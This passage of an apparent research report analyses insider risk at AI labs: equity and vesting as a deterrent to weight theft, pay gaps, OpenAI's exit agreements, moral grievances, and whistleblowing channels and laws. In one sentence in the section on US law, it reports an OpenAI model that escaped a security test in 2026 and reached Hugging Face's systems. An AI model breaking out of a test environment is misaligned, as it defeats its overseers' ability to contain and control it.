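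Competition for researchers intensified in the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to AllMind, a site that summarizes financial news, the Wall Street Journal reported that both Meta and Google were recruiting with packages above $100 million. These offers went to a few sought-after people and are a poor guide to ordinary pay at Meta or Google DeepMind. In August, OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to the technology news site CTech.

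The labs also relaxed their vesting rules. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff. xAI had made a similar change that summer (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025)). Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any stock. Walker saw the change as a way to win scarce engineers from other labs.

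Staff at Meta and Google DeepMind receive stock in companies that have been public for years, so they can generally sell it soon after it vests. xAI now belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), which did not list its shares until June 2026.

### Anthropic's public listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, and its filings give an unusually detailed view of what a lab's employees own. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. At the listing price, the options were worth about $144 billion (1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91)) and the other awards about $91 billion. That is an average of about $44 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

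Few employees are likely to be close to that average. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million each (Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). If so, about 11% of the staff held at least a quarter of the total. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, and nearly all of the remaining 2,500 or so were still millionaires.

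Salaries vary far less. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that shortly before the listing, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers. Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified staff was "exceptionally intense."

Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). The first release covered up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Further releases, which also cover other shareholders, continue over the following year (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*).

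Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for Class E stock for employees other than the founders. This stock has no economic value and carries votes only on limited matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so Class E gives employees a formal role but little power.

### What a thief would forfeit

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that officials in positions of trust should post a bond and lose it if they behaved corruptly. Unvested stock works much the same way. Suppose an engineer has an $8 million grant that vests evenly over four years. After two years, $4 million is unvested. If the engineer steals weights then, with a 30% chance of being caught and losing all the unvested stock, the expected loss is 0.3 × $4 million, or $1.2 million.

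| Time since the grant | Unvested stock | Expected loss at a 30% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6 million | $1.8 million |
| 2 years | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| 3 years | $2 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 years | None | None |

The engineer would also risk losing their career and going to prison, so stock is only part of the deterrent. A lab can maintain that part by making new grants before the old ones fully vest, and a rising share price increases the value of unvested stock.

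The table assumes that the lab discovers the theft at once. Google took more than a year and a half to discover that Linwei Ding was copying its files. If the engineer stole weights after two years and the lab found out 18 months later, $3 million of the $4 million would have vested by then, and the engineer's expected loss would be only $300,000. Faster detection therefore makes equity a better deterrent, even if the lab is no more likely to catch the thief eventually.

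Forfeiture also has little effect on people who are about to leave. Just over half of CERT's "entitled independents," who stole intellectual property on their own, did so within a month of resigning. They would have lost any unvested stock by leaving anyway, so getting caught would not have increased that loss. A new employer may also replace the stock they give up, and a rival that has abolished its vesting cliff can do so sooner.

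Abolishing the cliff weakens the deterrent in the first year too. Just before a one-year cliff, the engineer in the example would still have $8 million to lose. With steady vesting from the first day, it would be about $6 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the engineer's expected loss from stealing would fall by about $600,000. But the change also removes an obvious source of grievance, because an employee dismissed after 11 months would no longer leave with no equity. This may be worthwhile if few thieves act in their first year and dismissals are a common cause of anger.

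Vested stock deters theft in a different way. If a theft of weights cut a lab's share price by 5%, an employee with $10 million in stock would lose $500,000 whether or not anyone identified the thief. Nobody knows how far the price would fall, and this deterrent ends once the employee sells. But the sale gives the employee cash, which makes a bribe of a given size less attractive. Courts can also award the lab damages out of the thief's savings.

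Unvested equity can also keep employees who pose a risk from leaving. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging an OpenAI meeting room, planned to stay until his stock vested. Most people who stay for that reason have done nothing wrong, but some of them resent the lab and would otherwise have left. In Greenberg's factories, workers who had somewhere else to go may have resigned instead of stealing. A researcher who cannot afford to give up $4 million by leaving is, in that respect, more like the workers who stayed.

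### Gaps between colleagues

Under equity theory, people judge their pay by comparing it with someone else's, and employees at a fast-growing lab have a lot to compare. Suppose Anthropic had granted one engineer $1 million in shares when the price was $2.91 and another the same amount at the listing price of $83. At listing, the first would have $28.5 million and the second $1 million for what may be the same job. The later hire may accept this difference as fair because the earlier one took a bigger risk by joining a young company. A difference in pay between two people who joined on the same day is harder to justify if the reason is that a rival tried to hire only one of them.

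The labs' leaders recognized this problem during the bidding in 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff in a memo published by Wired that he would fight to keep each of them, but not if it meant being unfair to others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that summer that the company would not match Meta's individual offers, arguing that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally talented colleague because Meta happened to pick them. His policy put fairness between colleagues ahead of keeping particular people, and it probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a lab whose stock was rising more slowly.

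OpenAI's special bonuses went to research and engineering teams, so staff in other departments presumably got none. The security staff and administrators who look after a lab's systems may be excluded from such bonuses, even though some of them have more access to the weights than most researchers.

Contractors usually receive no equity. Wired reported in 2025 that some contract workers who rated answers from Google's AI products earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others did the same work through a different agency for $18 to $22. That is a clear case of distributive unfairness, but raters do not normally have access to weights. A contractor who administers a cluster has far more opportunity to steal or damage a model, and has no unvested stock to lose.

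### What research finds about unequal pay

The best studies of pay gaps measure morale and effort more often than misconduct. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied.

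In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired factory workers in India for a month and randomly assigned each team either the same daily wage for everyone or different wages based on members' earlier productivity. Unequal pay lowered attendance by 18 percentage points and reduced output when workers could not easily see how much their colleagues produced. It had no detectable effect when they could see that the better-paid people produced more.

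Researchers' contributions are much harder to compare than factory workers' output. Several hundred people may contribute to one model, and managers may disagree about whose idea mattered most. An AI lab is therefore closer to the condition in which unequal pay did damage. With a published pay scale, employees would at least know what the lab rewards, although someone who disagrees with their place on it may still feel cheated.

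How employees react to a pay gap also depends on whom they compare themselves with. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022), Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that employees at a large Asian bank worked harder after learning that their managers earned more than they had thought, perhaps because they hoped to be promoted, but worked less after learning the same about their peers. On this evidence, the founders' fortunes of about $20 billion each may cause less resentment inside Anthropic than a gap of a few million dollars between two engineers who work together.

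These results may be a reason to keep pay secret. In the cheating experiments by John, Loewenstein and Rick, too, participants on the lower rate cheated more when everyone knew the rates. But secrecy is hard to maintain at a frontier lab. Rivals tell candidates what they are worth, and once a company is public, anyone who knows when a colleague joined can guess roughly what that colleague's stock is worth. Employees who have to guess may also imagine a larger gap than exists, or suspect that the company is hiding something. If pay gaps will become known anyway, a lab probably does better to explain them first.

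The most relevant evidence on pay and theft comes from convenience stores. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (2012), Clara Xiaoling Chen and Tatiana Sandino compared stores' losses of goods and cash with how well the stores paid relative to similar competitors nearby. Stores that paid relatively more lost less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in staff, monitoring and local conditions. The study could not rule out every other difference between the stores, and shop workers' needs are very different from those of AI researchers. Still, losses were linked to pay relative to the alternatives, which a bidding war also changes. An offer to one person raises what colleagues think they could earn elsewhere, so a lab can pay more than ever and still have more staff who feel underpaid.

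### Stock ownership and wrongdoing

Employees who own part of the company have some reason to protect it from misconduct by colleagues, and a colleague is often the only person in a position to notice that someone has copied a model. Richard Freeman, Douglas Kruse and Joseph Blasi examined a survey of more than 40,000 workers at 14 American companies that shared profits or ownership with their staff. Workers with a larger stake in the company's success were more likely to say they would do something about a colleague who was not working hard enough, such as speaking to the colleague or a supervisor. The survey covered only shirking, and reporting a friend who has copied a model is a much bigger step.

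Stock can also give employees a reason to keep quiet about problems that would lower the share price if exposed. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in a 2016 study that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

The evidence on executives is mixed. Burns and Kedia (2006) found more misreporting at companies whose chief executive's options were more sensitive to the share price, but found no such link for stock or other kinds of pay. Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) compared companies accused of accounting fraud with similar companies and found no consistent link between fraud and executives' equity.

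False accounts can raise a company's share price, at least for a while, whereas a theft of weights would probably lower it. The research on misreporting therefore gives little reason to think that stock would encourage employees to steal a model. It does suggest that stock, which gives employees a reason to prevent a theft, could also give them a reason to conceal one that has already happened. An employee who discovered a theft shortly before the end of a lock-up would have a strong financial reason to hope that nobody announced it, and so would the managers deciding whether to investigate.

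### OpenAI's exit agreements

Under an OpenAI rule that had nothing to do with theft, departing employees could lose their stock for criticizing the company. The rule became public in May 2024, after two well-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted that day, Piper wrote that employees who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

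OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work that people had already done, whereas forfeiting unvested stock means losing pay for future work. Under one termination letter, former employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested "units," OpenAI's term for its equity. Piper later reported two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days.

Altman responded on May 18. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. He promised the company would not take vested equity from anyone who declined to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his full statement, in which he took responsibility and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running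 OpenAI.

Former employees then gave Piper documents that cast doubt on this claim of ignorance. According to Gizmodo, some of the provisions that let OpenAI cancel equity carried the signatures of Altman, strategy chief Jason Kwon and former head of personnel Diane Yoon. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had reportedly signed the restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The signatures do not prove that the executives read every clause.

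OpenAI reversed its position in less than a week. On May 23, it began telling former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from existing ones.

The episode raised concerns about nearly every kind of justice. The threatened loss was distributively unfair because employees had earned the stock. Procedurally, they had a short deadline and little chance to object, since so much money depended on signing. Anyone who first learned of the condition when they left could also feel that OpenAI had broken a promise about their pay. The secrecy made it harder for employees to warn each other, and anyone who believed that the executives had known would find the later explanation informationally unfair.

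Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was one of the people who refused to sign. He expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth to remain free to criticize the company, though in the end he did not have to. The threat also failed to stop others from passing confidential company papers to a reporter. They thought they might lose millions by doing so, but they wanted to disclose the rule meant to keep former employees silent.

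Nobody has publicly linked the agreements to a theft of weights or technical secrets. The episode still supports the fourth premise, since OpenAI quickly removed a serious grievance and gave up only a power it said it had never used. The reversal probably repaired the financial wrong better than the loss of trust. A lab can still use forfeiture against thieves without repeating OpenAI's mistake. It could tell employees the rule before they accept the stock, limit it to proven theft or sabotage, and let someone independent of management hear appeals.

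### People whom money does not deter

Many serious insiders act for money. Among the American spies in Herbig's collection, money was a far more common main motive than disgruntlement. Equity may therefore improve security more by making theft financially unattractive than by making employees feel fairly paid.

But a buyer who paid the engineer in the example more than $1.2 million would cover the expected loss of stock. That sum is a small fraction of the training costs that RAND cited for leading models, so a government or a large company could offer ten times as much and still pay far less than it would cost to train one. The stock would then do little to deter the engineer, though the threat of prison still might.

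Money has even less influence on someone who acts from conviction. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his wealth for the right to speak, which is lawful, but someone with equally strong beliefs might accept the same loss to publish a model. Labs that look for commitment to a mission may hire more people like this. Fore reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI development for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A candidate who really would not mind might be hard to bribe, but would also care little about forfeiting stock.

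Equity is also a weaker safeguard against blackmail, because an employee may fear exposure or harm to a relative more than the loss of $4 million. The sudden wealth of lab employees may even attract criminals who would otherwise have ignored them. Former employees who return to sabotage a system, as many did in Keeney and colleagues' study, have no unvested stock left to lose.

If a foreign intelligence service sends an agent to apply for a job at a lab, the agent has no grievance that better pay could remove. The lab's salary is extra income on top of the agent's real job, and a generous vesting schedule gives the agent an ordinary reason to stay for years.

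## Disagreement over a lab's mission, and the channels for raising it

A moral grievance is an employee's belief that the employer has violated its stated purpose and has not corrected this. It is a harder case for the fourth premise, that labs can reduce grievance, than a complaint about pay, because a raise does not resolve it. A lab can listen to employees, explain its decision, change it, or let them take the complaint to an outside authority. Fair treatment seems to stop many people from fighting a former employer, but it may work less well on those who think a decision is morally wrong.

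### Broken purpose and personal mistreatment

In a moral grievance, unlike a complaint about personal mistreatment, the victims are other people, and the lab may have treated the employee very well. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of Principle*, extended the idea of the psychological contract to such grievances. They argued that people can work partly in return for an employer's support of a cause, and feel betrayed if the employer neglects it. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. An employee who had joined because of that language could feel wronged even if they lost no money.

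Moral grievance is narrower than ideology because it depends on the lab having broken its word. Someone who thinks all AI models should be open may object to a lab that keeps its models closed, even if that lab never promised to publish them. A lab can keep its promises, or avoid making ones it may have to drop, but it can't adopt the convictions of everyone it hires.

Moral and personal complaints often overlap. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and Fortune reported that the team never received it. The shortage was grounds for a distributive complaint and also evidence that the team's purpose was being neglected, so more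 computing power might have addressed both concerns.

Some people leave on ethical grounds without accusing their employer of much. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told reporters he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would push it to cut corners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who had left the company that February, said he was proud of his work there, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. An apology or a better appeals process would probably not have kept either of them, since neither described a wrong that Anthropic could correct.

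### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaks and theft

Employees with a moral grievance can do very different things about it, and people on both sides of these disputes tend to blur them.

| Act | Who receives what | Usual legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Colleagues, managers or the board hear an objection | Lawful, but an employer can often dismiss the employee anyway |
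| Protected whistleblowing | A person or authority named in a statute receives a report of a violation or danger | The employer may not retaliate |
| Unauthorized disclosure to the press | A journalist receives confidential information | Usually a breach of contract, with little protection |
| Theft or release of weights | The employee, a buyer or the public gets a working model | Potentially a serious crime |

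Open letters and public resignations reach outsiders, but they normally express opinions without revealing secrets, so they are closer to dissent than to leaks.

Suppose an engineer publishes a lab's weights out of a belief that powerful models should belong to everyone. Whatever the motive, the engineer has reported no wrongdoing and has given a working model to people who want to misuse it. The engineer could have argued for open models without taking the weights. Willison (2026) describes a public dispute in summer 2026 in which Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weights models and published its own position. An Anthropic engineer who disagreed could have said so, or moved to a company that publishes its models.

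An engineer who leaks model weights has a slightly better argument if the lab once promised openness. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, so an engineer there might claim to be holding the company to its word. That would make the complaint a moral grievance, but the lab still couldn't recall the leaked copies.

A researcher who copies documents to prove a safety breach is harder to classify, because it depends on what they copy and who receives it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists leaks to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents outside the company's systems "unless protected by law." It also allows staff to go to an outside authority without informing OpenAI first. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people have immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official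 or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, or disclosures about dangers that break no law.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave largely the same copied internal documents to a regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to the press, through the Wall Street Journal. A lab's researcher would be in a stronger position with one relevant test report than with an entire research archive. They would almost never need the weights as evidence, since an investigator could test the model on the lab's own computers.

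### Protests and contested dismissals

Staff protest has sometimes changed what a company does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, giving a new grievance to anyone who had stayed because of it. Google has also punished protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while organizers said some of those dismissed had not taken part.

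In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signers were asking their employers to keep limits that a rival had already refused to drop, so employees apparently compare labs' principles as well as their pay.

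A lab can't always satisfy people who care about its mission, because they may disagree about what the mission requires. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. In their letter, they accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission and claimed it had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Altman returned within five days. Many of the signers expected to sell shares soon at a high price, so the letter doesn't show how much they cared about the mission.

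After the resignations of 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They accepted that staff should use such a process first once it existed, but wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until then. This gives a lab a practical reason to create one.

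OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April, for reasons the two sides dispute. Press reports said the company accused him of leaking. He said in an interview that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. After a security incident, he had also written to the board that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign theft of its weights and methods. Aschenbrenner says the company told him this memo was a major reason it fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. No court has settled the matter, and both accounts could be partly true, since a company may punish a minor breach more harshly if it already considers the employee troublesome.

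Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation, and employees still at the company may decide for themselves whether it was.

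Dissent can also have management's support. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) quotes OpenAI's endorsement. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 signers that day. Of these, 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous, although at least one of the companies had endorsed the letter. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may only have wanted privacy.

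Coxon's resignation had a similar reception. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had disclosed no documents, but within days three senators were reportedly working on a safety bill motivated largely by the resignation (Semafor, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

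None of these disputes led to a known theft of weights, but this is again weak evidence that moral objectors pose little risk. Suppose 2,000 protesters each worked at a lab for a year with access to weights, which is a generous estimate. Even if each had a 15 in 10,000 chance of stealing them, there would still be about a 5% chance of no thefts. Moral objectors could therefore be several times as likely to steal weights as the earlier examples assumed, and there might still have been no thefts so far.

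### How the labs' own channels work

OpenAI's policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for what it calls AI safety concerns. Employees can take a misconduct complaint to a manager, to several departments or to an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the complaint within two business days, assign an investigator without a conflict of interest, and give an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, staff may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

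Safety concerns get a looser review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Its compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the company has already made a proper business decision. OpenAI warns that employees will not always be completely satisfied with the outcome.

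The policy does well on some of Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure and badly on others. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy met eight of them at least in part and was the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. But the policy describes no appeal, so it fails Leventhal's rule of correctability. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce in court any promises that go beyond existing law. A researcher with a moral grievance may therefore get a prompt, courteous answer but have no way to get the decision reconsidered.

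Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system, sends anonymous reports to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praises Anthropic's promise to monitor how well the system works. The channel doesn't cover complaints that the scaling policy is itself too weak, because those don't allege a breach. Many moral grievances are of that kind, including any over Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier commitment to pause.

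In November 2025, shortly before both policies appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a researcher who reports that a lab has broken its own framework may now be reporting a violation of state law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees who report a violation of it. If an employee reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the act protects them only if they are a "covered employee,"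 meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). It is also unclear exactly who is covered, and an engineer who runs a training cluster and happens to discover a danger might not be. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, which leaves out some people with extensive access to a lab's systems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism of other late amendments.

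Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any report they make. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors not accused of wrongdoing must see the reports and responses at least quarterly. Regular updates provide informational justice. OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates, though the company may provide them in practice.

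The European Union protects a wider group, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees. Under its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, people can report suspected breaches of EU law internally or to an authority. They can also go to the press and keep their protection, but only if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if they reasonably expect that involving an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. The EU's AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that officials opened a secure reporting tool for AI staff in late 2025. According to METR's guide for lab employees (2026), enforcement of the EU's code for general-purpose AI starts in August 2026.

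The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in it, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

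The bill has been in a Senate committee since its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, also has a whistleblower section. As of late August Congress had passed none of them. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in legal protection with the OpenAI model that escaped a security test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

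Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list several weaknesses. An employer might defeat a claim by showing that it had responded in some way to the danger. The bill does not say whether damages include unvested equity, and it does nothing for foreign staff whose visas depend on the lab. It also does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even after every official channel has failed.

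### Does a hearing prevent retaliation and leaks?

Most whistleblowers try their employer first. AIWI reports that 75% of people whose information led to successful SEC cases in 2021 had raised the matter internally, and a journalist writing in Transformer says almost all of their own sources had tried an official channel before talking to the press. This suggests a better response could have kept some disclosures inside the company. But this evidence leaves out people whose complaints the company resolved and people who gave up, so it can't show how often a good channel prevents a leak.

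Internal reporting also carries a risk of retaliation. According to AIWI, 95% of SEC-documented retaliation cases involve internal reporters. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally, their rate of retaliation would be about six times that of people who went straight to the SEC. This is only a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different groups, and part of the gap exists because employers can't punish reports they don't know about. Even so, a careful employee has reason to avoid the hotline, and a lab that wants people to use it has to make retaliation visibly rare.

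The best evidence that fair handling prevents disputes comes from studying dismissals. For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant*, Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had recently lost their jobs. According to a later summary by the psychologist Joel Brockner, 17% of those who felt the process had been very unfair sued for wrongful termination, compared with 1% of those who felt it had been very fair. People who sue may remember their treatment as worse than it was, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

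*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes NAVEX data on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Well-run companies may simply encourage more reports, so the reporting did not necessarily cause the difference. Even so, a low number of reports at a lab is not necessarily good news.

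Moral conviction may weaken these effects. In 2000 American officials had to decide whether Elián González, a Cuban child, should stay with relatives in Miami or return to Cuba with his father. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed people before and after federal agents removed him from the relatives' home. Among those who felt strongly that one outcome was morally right, reactions afterward depended on whether they got that outcome and little on how fair they had thought the process beforehand. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler (2008), people who read about a court verdict that offended their moral convictions were more likely to keep a borrowed pen, although its owner had nothing to do with the case.

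Folger and colleagues (1979) found that having a say could make people more resentful of a poor outcome if they learned that others also thought it unfair. This could happen at a lab, where a researcher who loses an argument about safety can often find colleagues who agree.

The fourth premise holds only in part for moral grievance. Labs can remove some causes of grievance by keeping their promises, and they can probably persuade more people to complain or resign rather than retaliate. No study has measured whether these steps reduce leaks or thefts of weights from AI labs.

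### Treating dissenters as a risk

Open dissent is a weak warning sign of theft, because dissent is common at these labs and theft is very rare. Some security staff will still want to treat it as a warning sign, since Joshua Schulte and many of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study made no secret of their resentment. But suppose a lab has 200 open dissenters and each is ten times as likely to steal weights as in the earlier example, or one in 1,000 a year. Investigating all of them would catch one thief every five years at best, and would teach the other 199 to keep their objections to themselves.

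That silence would harm security. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he was warning about the theft of weights in the memo that caused offense. The employees most willing to annoy their managers may also be the ones who report a badly protected server or a colleague who has copied a model. In Schulte's case, the useful warning sign was that he restored his own access rights, and a lab can act on that kind of breach whatever the person thinks of its mission.

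Openness also carries risks. According to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out. To judge a serious safety complaint, reviewers may need to know about an unreleased model's abilities or how the lab trained it, and each investigator, lawyer or regulator who reads the file could pass that information on. But secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice when a lab ignores its own test results. If only 20 people can see the results, nobody else can raise the problem.

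Labs can reduce this conflict by letting employees complain without giving everyone who hears the complaint access to technical details. The "Right to Warn" signers accepted that companies should protect trade secrets. An employee can usually report that a lab skipped a required test without describing the model's architecture, and a few vetted reviewers can inspect the evidence on the lab's own systems.

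## Supportive management as a safeguard: the evidence

Managers deal with staff every day, so the fourth premise, that labs can reduce grievance, depends partly on ordinary management, such as whether a supervisor answers a complaint or notices that someone is exhausted. Researchers at CERT, the Carnegie Mellon program behind the model of insider sabotage, have argued since 2016 that supportive management lowers insider risk. Their direct evidence consists of three case histories, a survey with 23 usable responses and a simulation. Nobody appears to have shown that a supportive management program reduced serious incidents.

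### Support and fairness

Perceived organizational support is employees' belief that the organization values their work and cares about their well-being. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger and colleagues published the standard questionnaire for measuring it in 1986. In the long version, employees mark how far they agree with 36 statements, such as that the organization "would forgive an honest mistake on my part." Some statements are negative, such as that the organization would ignore any complaint, and researchers reverse those scores before averaging.

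Employees answering questions about justice judge outcomes, decisions and personal treatment, while those answering questions about support say what they think the organization's attitude to them is. For example, a researcher might score high on justice because they consider the lab's committee for allocating computing power fair, but low on support because they believe the lab would readily replace them with someone cheaper.

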